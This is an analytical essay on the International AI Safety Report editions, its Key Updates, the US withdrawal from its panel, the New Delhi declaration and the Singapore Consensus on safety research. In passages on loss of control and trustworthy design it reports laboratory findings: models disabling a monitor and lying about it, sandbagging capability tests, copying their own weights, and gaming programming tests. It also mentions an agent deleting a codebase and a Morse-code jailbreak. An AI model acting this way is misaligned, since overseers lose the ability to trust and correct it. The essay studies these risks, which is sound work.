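Task length is the clearest case, because the measuring method changed along with the models. METR, the American non-profit that produces the time horizons, revised its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). On the new set, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, well above the roughly two hours in the update, although the model had not changed. METR then corrected its statistics in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

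The increase to 16 hours is at least 4.5-fold from the revised figure for GPT-5, rather than the eightfold suggested by the two hours printed in October 2025. A 4.5-fold increase is still very fast for about seven months, and it could be an underestimate because METR considers its current tasks unreliable above 16 hours.

The choice of threshold can also make AI seem to have got worse. According to the second full edition, published in February 2026, agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026, *AI Safety*). The October figure was "over two hours", but it allowed the model to fail half the time, while the February figure was for tasks it could do dependably.

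Despite these corrections, a minister could still have relied on the update a year later to judge whether AI was improving quickly. But a regulator who had copied one of its scores into a rule as the threshold for requiring extra safeguards would have had to rewrite the rule within months.

### Which risk findings grew firmer

The evidence on cyberattacks strengthened most. In January 2025 the experts had found that AI could handle hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. In October they cited a contest held by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. AI companies reported that criminal and state-linked groups were using their models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged it almost certain that AI would make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. It remained unclear whether attackers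 or defenders gain more. An attacker needs only one flaw but must usually take several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice.

The findings on biological weapons changed but remained inconclusive. In one study, AI models solved problems in virology laboratory procedures better than 94% of the experts tested. But many of the studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and researchers still disagreed about whether current models would substantially help a realistic attacker. The precautions taken by the three companies reflect their uncertainty rather than a proven danger.

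Whether models could escape human control also remained an open question. The findings on test recognition added a reason for concern that the January edition had lacked, but the updates did not claim that models could do so. That caveat about laboratory evidence held for less than a year. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Bengio, as co-chair of the UN panel, said the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*).

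The evidence on jobs was more reassuring than the January warning. Many workers had adopted AI, but total employment and wages had changed little. One study did find a possible decline in jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The first update also covered AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Some have tens of millions of users. Research suggested that companions could reduce loneliness but also foster dependence.

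Neither update revisited privacy, copyright, environmental damage or the concentration of AI research in a few countries. The first was limited to areas with significant new evidence, so leaving these subjects out did not mean the experts had withdrawn their findings. But the 2026 edition also dropped several of them, so the January 2025 edition remains the series' last full account of those subjects.

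### Reception and the months since February 2026

Much of the publicity for the updates came from the team itself, through the two press releases and the article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Transformer's interview with Bengio in February 2026 cited the October update mainly for the argument that a yearly report was too slow. The clearest official use is a mention by the Australian department, which republished the first update's main findings on its website.

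The publicity also overstated government support. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the update had the "backing of 30 countries", and the press releases used similar words, but those countries had only nominated advisers. The release for the second full edition more accurately described it as backed by an advisory panel with nominees from the countries (PR Newswire, 2026).

No third Key Update seems to have appeared since the February 2026 edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted two when it revised its page on 1 June 2026. By October 2026, eight months had passed since that edition, nearly as long as the gap that had led Bengio to publish the first update. The UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to the Hungarian news story *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön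 a nagy ugrás* (Infostart, 2026). At that rate, it would grow two- to fourfold in eight months.

More frequent updates would help only readers who receive them promptly. In Kenya, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered a presentation of the February edition at Daystar University in September 2026. It repeated the edition's estimate, by then at least seven months old, that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. The general findings on deepfakes and scams were probably still useful to that audience, but the usage figure was not a reliable estimate of current use.

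Bengio has also had another outlet since July 2026, when the UN panel he co-chairs published a preliminary report. The panel published a shorter report on AI agents in September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The September report served much the same purpose as a Key Update, but it went to the UN General Assembly, which the two 2025 updates did not.

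## The February 2026 report and the withdrawal of the United States

Bengio's team released the second full edition of the Report on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. They had reviewed research that appeared before December 2025, so the newest evidence was again about two months old at release. The British government had commissioned the edition and supplied most of the secretariat, and Bengio was again responsible for the text. The main change was that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, no longer had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel.

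### Who took part

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a nominee on the panel | 30 | 29 |
| Ministers' forewords | UK and France, jointly | UK and India, separately |
| Writers | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 32 | 24 |
| Companies and organisations that reviewed drafts | 33 | 48 |
| Sections on systemic risks | 6 | 2 |

The only difference between the two lists of countries is that the United States is missing from the second. China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine all kept their seats, and the EU, the OECD and the UN each sent an adviser again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a short notice on Bengio's website, gives the figures as 29 nations and three organisations. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) has "more than 30 countries and international organisations",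 and the edition itself uses nearly the same words. This is correct, since the total is 32, but a reader who remembered the "30 countries" of the first edition could easily miss that one had gone. The first edition also gave every nominee's name and employer, while the second lists only the countries and refers readers to a website for the nominees.

American scientists and companies stayed involved after their government withdrew. At least ten of the 33 writers worked at American universities or research institutes, including Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Princeton. OpenAI, which had not reviewed the first edition, reviewed this one, as did Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. China, by contrast, kept its government nominee, and two Tsinghua professors remained senior advisers, but no Chinese company is listed as a reviewer of the second edition. Zhipu had been the only one to review the first. The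 outside review was otherwise broader than before, and much better documented than for the two Key Updates. About 70 individuals also commented informally.

The forewords changed in tone as well as authorship. In 2025 Kyle and Chappaz wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption, prosperity and growth, and did not use the word "risk". Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, was more specific. He called safety and security "critical priorities", named tests for dangerous capabilities as a practical method, and wrote that global AI risk management was still immature.

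### A narrower scope

The focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities removed bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright from the report, as Bengio and colleagues noted in a footnote. It also removed the sections on the concentration of AI research in a few countries and of the market in a few companies, which the footnote does not mention. The section on jobs still covers part of the gap between countries, citing an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. On market concentration, Bengio complained in his launch interview with Transformer that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies.

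The main reason the team gave for the change is that a careful review is most useful where the science is least settled. They also wanted to complement the UN's scientific panel rather than duplicate it, and they pointed out that the Bletchley Declaration had itself singled out the frontier as a source of particular safety risks. (The declaration also mentions fairness and privacy, as they acknowledged.)

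The argument from uncertainty is reasonable, but it does not explain the selection very well. The edition kept deepfakes and scams, for which the evidence is among the firmest it contains, and dropped copyright, although Bengio had described the law on it in January 2025 as uncertain and under litigation in several countries. The edition also came out about five months before the UN panel's first report, which it was meant to complement. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, that report informed a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Poorer countries had the most reason to object to this delay. Vaishnaw used his foreword to ask for fair access to computing power and data, and the team had just dropped the section on the global research divide, which covered that subject.

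Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued after Paris that a narrow focus on the most advanced models would make American support easier to win. The subjects dropped from the report overlap with the American complaints in Paris, which reportedly included diversity and the environment. The team planned the edition between February and July 2025, so they would have known about those complaints. There is no evidence that they chose the scope to please Washington, and if they did, the United States withdrew anyway.

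### What the second edition found

In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues described "a high degree of convergence" among the contributors on the core findings, which were that AI capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing risk were improving but remained insufficient. In January 2025 the contributors had instead stressed that they disagreed on questions "minor and major".

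The agreement is modest, though. Someone who thinks loss of control is a fantasy and someone who expects it within ten years could both accept all three statements. The contributors still disagreed about how fast AI would improve, how severe the risks might become and whether existing safeguards would be adequate, the questions ministers would most like them to answer.

For its projections, the report relied partly on outside forecasters and on the OECD, whose four scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to dramatic acceleration. If the trend in task length held until 2030, AI systems would be able to complete well-defined software tasks that take an engineer several days. Three months after the report, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, at 16 hours or more, about two working days. The report's forecast was probably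 cautious, although it may assume a higher success rate.

The team also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Leading models could pass medical exams, yet in one study they gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. AI systems also remained "jagged", able to answer expert-level science questions but struggling to count the objects in a picture.

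The evidence on jobs was mixed. In one estimate, AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. As in the first Key Update, studies found no effect on overall employment but fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations. On one online freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT came out. Economists disagreed about how AI would affect jobs in the future, largely because they disagreed about whether it would eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

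A new section on human autonomy covered the effects of relying on AI for thinking and companionship. Early studies suggested that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and make people trust a system's output without checking it.

The Second Key Update had left this edition to discuss how societies can withstand AI-related harm. Bengio and colleagues sorted the measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, an organisation can require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected parts of its network, restore its data from offline backups and report the incident so that others learn from it. This is more useful to a hospital manager than anything in the two updates. But these are mostly long-standing precautions, and the team found little research on how well they work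 against AI. They also found that known funding was small. The UK's AI Security Institute had awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting society's systems, while private investment in generative AI had reached $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The largest pledge, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, also covers other causes.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the evidence dilemma more fairly than the first edition did. Its introduction states that early interventions could be "ineffective or even harmful", where the first edition mentioned only ineffective or unnecessary measures. This is closer to Vance's objection, though the report still does not try to estimate how much harm a bad rule could do.

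### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The second edition kept all three risks, with more evidence for each than a year before. The team became more confident about what AI systems can do than about how much harm would follow.

In January 2025 Bengio's team called the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks growing but "currently limited". State-backed hackers were exploring how to use AI to survey their targets. In one set of hacking exercises, models working without guidance solved none of the challenges that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. By February 2026 the team had found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers were using AI in real operations. In one intrusion, which an AI company reported in November 2025, the attackers automated 80–90% of the work and stepped in only at critical decisions.

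The team did not conclude that AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall. They thought it had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but was probably a secondary factor in data theft and ransomware. An increase in reported attacks can also reflect better detection. Both editions left open whether attackers or defenders gain more. The team also wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish on its own, a statement that became outdated five months later when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

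**Biological weapons.** The 2025 edition described models whose plans for making pathogens and toxins surpassed those of experts with a PhD, but it was unclear whether a novice could carry out those plans. The clearest new evidence in 2026 came from an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Participants worked on harmless stand-ins for the steps in acquiring a biological weapon, and AI systems without safeguards helped them substantially more than the internet alone. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models. The new result comes from a company's own publication, and Bengio and colleagues wanted larger studies to confirm it.

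Specialised tools were another concern, because researchers had used one biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about physical obstacles. Some experts think most novices would still fail to get equipment and regulated materials or carry out difficult procedures, however good the advice. Researchers can't easily settle this, because a realistic test could break the law or an arms treaty.

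The judgement on loss of control changed least. Both editions stated that existing systems could not escape human control and that experts differed widely on whether future ones would. The 2025 edition reported "rudimentary versions" of some of the relevant abilities, and the 2026 edition described "early signs" that were more advanced.

These signs came from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. One model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server. But models still failed at practical steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and lost track of long tasks.

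The 2026 edition also explains more clearly what a loss of control would require. An AI system would need the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. The 2025 edition treated the place of deployment mainly as a complication. Making it a separate condition matters for policy because a government can restrict an AI system's access to a power grid without first determining whether the system has dangerous goals.

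The 2026 report is vaguer than the 2025 report about how likely experts think loss of control is. The 2025 report listed experts who thought it likely as a separate group. The 2026 report contrasts those who find it implausible with those who find it likely enough to deserve attention, so readers can no longer tell that some experts expect it to happen. Bengio was blunter in his interview with Transformer, saying that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could not be "in total denial" about them.

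### How the United States left

In an interview at the launch, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Governments do not approve the text, so declining to sign meant not nominating an adviser, which would have put the country's name at the front of the Report. Since the United States had commented on drafts, it seems to have objected less to taking part in the review than to having its name on the result.

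The American nominee in January 2025 was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The advisory panel for the Key Updates of October and November 2025 had members from the same number of countries as the first edition's panel, which suggests that the United States still had a seat then. If so, it gave up the seat between late November and early February, about when advisers would have been reading the last drafts. Bengio did not give a date for the withdrawal.

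The Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, so any explanation is a guess. The simplest is that the United States is retreating from international bodies in general. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. In September 2025, it spoke out at the UN Security Council against all multilateral initiatives on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The same month, Axios (2025) reported that no American officials spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event on "red lines" for AI held alongside the UN General Assembly. Officials from Finland, Singapore and India did speak, as did participants from the Chinese and Canadian safety institutes.

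But the United States did not withdraw completely. Sixteen days after the Report came out, it joined a declaration in New Delhi with more than 80 other countries, and it continued to take part in joint tests of AI models with other governments. It was therefore not avoiding international cooperation on principle.

The United States may instead have left because it disliked the Report's subject. Vance had said in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the New Delhi declaration, unlike the Report, contains neither "safety" nor "risk". Disagreement over one finding is a less likely reason if the rules for the first edition still applied, because they let an adviser who still objected at the end ask for a footnote recording a different view. No American official has confirmed that dislike of the subject was the reason, and an agency may simply have let the nomination lapse.

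The withdrawal had little immediate effect on the Report. The writers already had the US government's comments on earlier drafts, and American researchers did much of the writing. Bengio responded mildly, saying "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

In the longer term, the withdrawal hurts the Report's uptake in the United States. The British rules asked panel members to promote the findings at home, and the United States now has no official with that task. American civil servants who want to cite the Report must cite a document on which their own government declined to be listed. The withdrawal could also affect the content. In both editions, the team complained that governments keep much of the evidence on biological weapons secret. An American nominee could not have handed over classified material, but one with access to it might have warned the writers where the public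 evidence was misleading. The remaining 29 governments can still give such warnings, but few of them are likely to know as much about the leading American models.

### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted India's emphasis on development with the attention to frontier risks and safety guardrails at the three earlier summits. This contrast overstates the attention to safety at the Paris summit, where the hosts had already moved away from it.

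*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) contains the full text and lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The counts probably differ because some countries joined later, as an Indian government notice is titled *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (NeGD).

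The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused the Paris statement, endorsed this one, as did China and Russia. Of the 29 countries with an adviser on the Report, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list. Participation was therefore wider than in Paris and included both leading AI powers, but in exchange the text said very little about danger.

The New Delhi declaration covers access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social inclusion, skills and energy efficiency. It comes closest to addressing safety in a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. They also note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". That describes the work of Bengio's team reasonably well,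 but the signatories do not name the Report or any of the earlier summits. In Paris they had praised Bletchley and Seoul and used the word "safe". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, which may help explain why so many governments accepted it.

Governments had settled this wording before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to member states on 10 February, already contains the security passage in its final form. The Report had been public for one week by then. PR Newswire's release said the Report's findings would "inform discussions" in New Delhi, and Narayan wrote in his foreword that the summit would showcase it. Delegates may well have discussed it, but by then they were unlikely to change the declaration.

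Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from New Delhi, but that countries can coordinate informally and that such summits help them do so. The official record shows little sign of this help. The two ministers welcomed the Report in their forewords, which counts only as a mention, the lowest level of uptake. Vaishnaw had praised its practical approaches to testing AI for dangerous capabilities, but the declaration his government brokered two weeks later does not refer to dangerous capabilities.

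## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities

Bengio's team points out gaps in the science of AI safety, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend policies for closing them. On 26 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, the government of Singapore brought scientists together to decide which gaps researchers should work on. The scientists listed technical problems that, if solved, would make general-purpose AI safer, and called the list the Singapore Consensus. It was published on 8 May, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's notice, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

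### The meeting and the draft

Davies (2025) reports in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Singapore did not want to wait for the next summit in India. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the meeting, told her that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Most were researchers, company staff and civil servants, though Davies called them "leaders". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists their names and employers. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two Chinese AI laboratories, in Shanghai and Beijing. Yi Zeng, who had been China's nominee to the Report's advisory panel, took part, as did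 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued after Paris that safety needed dedicated processes. The British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office sent staff. The list includes no one from a US federal agency or a Chinese AI developer.

Eight people planned the content, among them Bengio, Tegmark, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Tsinghua professors, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang. They based a consultation draft on the Report and about a dozen published research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Every participant could comment on the draft in writing or in person, and the organisers revised it over several rounds. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency.

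Song and colleagues describe no vote, signing or rule for settling disputes. They write that they designed the text "to synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and that contributors spoke in their individual capacities. Listed contributors took part and had the chance to comment, but they may not agree with every sentence. The Singapore process has no published equivalent of the Report's footnotes for dissenting advisers, so readers cannot see what anyone objected to.

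Singapore's government convened the meeting and lent staff to help write the document. It endorsed the document by commissioning it in this way, but there is no record that any government approved the text.

### Three areas of research

Song and colleagues group the problems by the stage at which a safeguard works: assessing how dangerous a system is, building it to be trustworthy, and controlling it after release. The areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to a chatbot's design if the product is defined to include the filter, but to its control if the product is defined as the language model alone.

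Much of the work on assessing risk concerns poor measurement. Song and colleagues cite a study in which changing simple features of the experiment produced very different results about an AI system's values. They propose a "metrology" of AI risk, a science of measurement that would let two laboratories test the same model and get the same answer. Tests also miss dangers. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

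A developer that opens its model to an outside auditor risks having it stolen, and an auditor who reveals the test questions risks having the developer train the model to pass them. Song and colleagues want "double-blind" infrastructure, in which the auditor cannot directly see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see the exact tests. They think known methods could do this, but engineers would still have to build it, and someone would have to decide how much access each kind of test requires.

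To build a trustworthy system, developers have to specify what they want, design a system that does it, and verify the result. Each step can fail. When developers scored one AI system on programming tests, it wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. The Singapore Consensus lists finding such loopholes in a specification before a system exploits them as a research problem.

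Another research priority is to make safeguards on open-weight models durable. Song and colleagues also suggest leaving dangerous abilities out of a system from the start. The hardest systems to control combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field, and a robotic lawnmower is highly autonomous, but neither is difficult to control. Researchers could therefore look for ways to limit one of the three, for example by removing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects.

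Control after release includes basic measures such as an off-switch. A system that runs on many machines cannot be shut down from a single point, and one that is driving a car must hand over to a safe substitute before it stops. A future system might also act to prevent its own shutdown. A related problem is how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two strong systems could debate while a weaker one judges, or each system in a chain could supervise a slightly stronger one. An MIT group that includes Tegmark has proposed calculating how reliable such a chain would be. Song and colleagues also want ways for a website to verify which AI agent it is dealing with, so that someone can be held responsible for what the agent does.

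The Singapore Consensus leaves out AI policy and calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* noted that the omission was intentional. Leaving out policy must have made agreement easier, since an American and a Chinese scientist can both want a reliable off-switch for AI systems without agreeing on which government may order its use.

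### Why rivals might share safety research

Song and colleagues had to explain why companies and countries that compete over AI would cooperate on this research. They call some topics "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. AI companies and countries likewise gain when their competitors' systems are safe, because an AI accident can harm people far from the company that caused it, and a criminal can use a model from China or the United States to attack people in the other country.

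Song and colleagues took the argument from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), published the same month as the meeting. Siddiqui and another co-author, Robert Trager, took part in the Singapore meeting. Bucknall and colleagues observed that the United States and China already cooperate on AI research, and they compared four areas of technical safety by the risks of working with a rival. Some areas are riskier than others, so a government can cooperate in some and not in others. The Singapore list names verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising, though only "certain" examples of each.

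Data filters are a good example of a tool that is safe to share. Suppose an American company builds a program that recognises instructions for making pathogens and gives it to a Chinese competitor, which uses it to clean the training data for its next model. The Chinese model becomes less useful to terrorists, including those who want to attack the United States, and no better at anything else. The American company loses nothing, as long as it shares only the finished filter and not the dangerous documents used to build it. The 2026 revision of the Consensus lists such filters as an area of mutual interest, because they are easy to share and no developer benefits from having this material in its data.

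Now suppose the American company wants to know whether its model could help someone attack a power station. Its testers give the model hacking tools, break the attack into steps and adjust their instructions until the model finds a way in. The company can safely tell its competitor that the model crossed a danger threshold, and Song and colleagues think it may want to, so that others can prepare. But the method that made the model succeed also shows how to attack power stations, and the competitor could use it to build better hacking agents. Song and colleagues warn that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". Bucknall and Siddiqui's group raises the same concern about tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, which could leak national security information. For example, the test questions alone may reveal which steps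 weapons experts consider difficult.

The list includes better methods for drawing out harmful capabilities, because a test that misses a capability gives false reassurance. Some of the most valuable research is therefore among the hardest to share, a difficulty that Song and colleagues do not resolve.

The argument also depends on safety research giving little competitive advantage, which is not always true. Companies hesitate to use AI agents that make mistakes or fall for scams, so a developer that solved those problems would win customers and might want to keep the solution to itself. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because a crash is public whether or not the manufacturer reports it, while an AI company can often keep a failure secret. If the company reports the failure, its competitors can learn from it without sharing the embarrassment. Mutual interest is a good reason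 to set up a reporting system, but the law might still need to require companies to use it.

### Agreement on research, disagreement about risk

The participants agreed on a list of research problems, which is much less than agreeing on how large the risks are. Song and colleagues write that experts have no consensus on how likely a loss of control is, and quote the Report on the range of opinion, from implausible to likely. Davies's article nonetheless ran under a headline with the phrase "a global consensus for AI safety", and Tegmark told her that there was agreement after all.

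People this far apart can still support the same research. A sceptic who puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a thousand and a pessimist who puts it at one in three may both want a better test of whether AI systems resist being shut down. The sceptic expects the results to end the argument, while the pessimist expects them to serve as a warning. They would still disagree about how much to spend on the test and whether a company should delay a product until the results come in. Ministers have to decide these questions, and the Consensus does not help them much.

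The participants were also not a random sample of AI scientists. The organisers' page, Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives the aim as "to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important research areas. An organiser with that aim would naturally invite people who already think the subject important. Several participants had also worked on the Report, including Bengio, Yi Zeng and two of the writing coordinators, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, so the Consensus and the Report are not independent evidence for each other.

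Some sentences in the 2025 text go further than a list of problems needs to. Song and colleagues write that widely used AI systems place more value on their own existence than on human well-being. This claim is hard to reconcile with their own observation that tests of AI values give very different results depending on their design. Since nobody voted, it is unclear how many of the 100 participants would have defended the claim. The corresponding passage of the 2026 revision no longer includes it.

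That revision is bolder about risk in other places. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". Its section on loss of control still states that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but omits the 2025 passage on how widely experts disagree. It does add that assessing this risk is more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. Like the Report's second edition, the newer text covers more of the evidence and less of the range of opinion.

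### Priorities without a ranking

The Singapore Consensus (2025) lists research "priorities" but ranks very few of them. It has about 25 sections at the lowest level, most with several open problems. It often describes problems as "key" but gives no order of importance, budget or deadlines. A foundation could learn from it that both watermarks and off-switches need work, but not which to fund first. This breadth may explain the consensus, because a list that includes everyone's subject is easy to agree on.

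A common agenda can be useful even without a ranking. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's website, officials from IMDA describe the Consensus as a shared roadmap and a common language for international cooperation. They suggest, for example, that members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could use it to coordinate research and regulation. They also expect it to draw more universities into safety research. A common vocabulary helps because researchers who mean different things by "alignment" or "robustness" cannot easily compare results. A list can also expose neglected subjects. Song and colleagues cite a survey that found too little work on "model organisms", which are AI systems that researchers deliberately build with a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to see whether safety methods detect it.

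A ranking would also have forced the participants to settle the question they disagreed about most. Where they placed off-switches, for example, would have depended on how likely they considered loss of control. The list probably had to be unranked for all of them to take part. An unranked list still works well as a guide for researchers, who will choose problems that suit their skills anyway, but it is less useful to a funder, who has to turn down most proposals.

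Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues partly answered the objection in 2026. Their summary lists preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and finding ways to test and control systems that resist oversight as critical needs. A separate note for policymakers covers seven subjects, from cyberattacks to mental health, and identifies the research that experts consider most urgent in each. The note does not rank the subjects, but it helps funders by distinguishing those where research is the bottleneck from those where it isn't. On AI-generated child abuse images, for example, the science is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is that companies have not adopted common standards.

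The 2026 paper also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. A ranking of research problems could not create those incentives, which would have to come from the policies the Consensus excludes.

### The 2026 meeting and the revised document

The organisers had called the Consensus a "living document", and their revised text came out in July 2026, 14 months after the original. According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, a second meeting from 17 to 19 May 2026 again drew more than 100 participants, now from 13 countries. (The same page dates the first meeting to May 2025, the month the original was published.)

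Participation broadened. The list of contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, all absent in 2025. By contrast, the second edition of the Report had no reviewers from Chinese companies. The planning group kept its eight original members and grew to 14, at least four of whom work at Chinese institutions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft took part again, and India's technology ministry and the UN Development Programme were new. As in 2025, no contributor listed a US federal agency as an employer.

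The organisers followed much the same process as before, circulating a draft, collecting written and spoken comments and revising it. There is no record of a vote or signing. The organisers again exaggerated government support for the Report by calling it "backed" by the 29 governments that had nominated advisers.

The largest change in content is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that safeguards do not stop. In 2025 it was a short section at the end of the part on control. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made it a separate area because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, were by then only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The resilience research includes ways to patch vulnerable software faster and to screen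 orders for synthetic DNA. The separate section on metrology was dropped, although the Singapore Consensus still criticises tests for predicting real-world behaviour poorly.

Because the list is kept up to date, readers can follow a problem from one year to the next. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data could often undo the safeguards on open-weight models. By 2026, the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps. Removing the material before training, which the Second Key Update had favoured, made one model more than ten times as resistant as the usual methods applied afterwards. This is real progress, though several hundred steps would not stop a determined attacker, and the updated list does not attribute the progress to the Consensus.

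A companion report on AI agents covers practice as well as research, setting out ten principles for companies that build or use agents. One of them, "least privilege", means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The main document describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, which it could not have done without permission to delete files. The companion report also compares rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and says that practice is still immature where many agents work together.

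### Funding, projects and citations

There is little evidence that the Consensus has influenced anyone outside the meetings. The most direct claim about funding is in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), where Singapore's minister for digital development and information said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. She did not name a funder, a sum or a project, and no funding call that cites the Consensus has come to light.

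UK AISI, the British AI Security Institute, launched the Alignment Project to fund similar research in July 2025, two months after the Consensus came out. The project began with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. It later raised the total to £27 million and chose its first 60 grant recipients. The timing suggests that the Consensus may have influenced the project, but the institute does not credit the Consensus in its announcement. The institute's own research agenda was one of the sources for the Consensus, so any influence may have run in the other direction.

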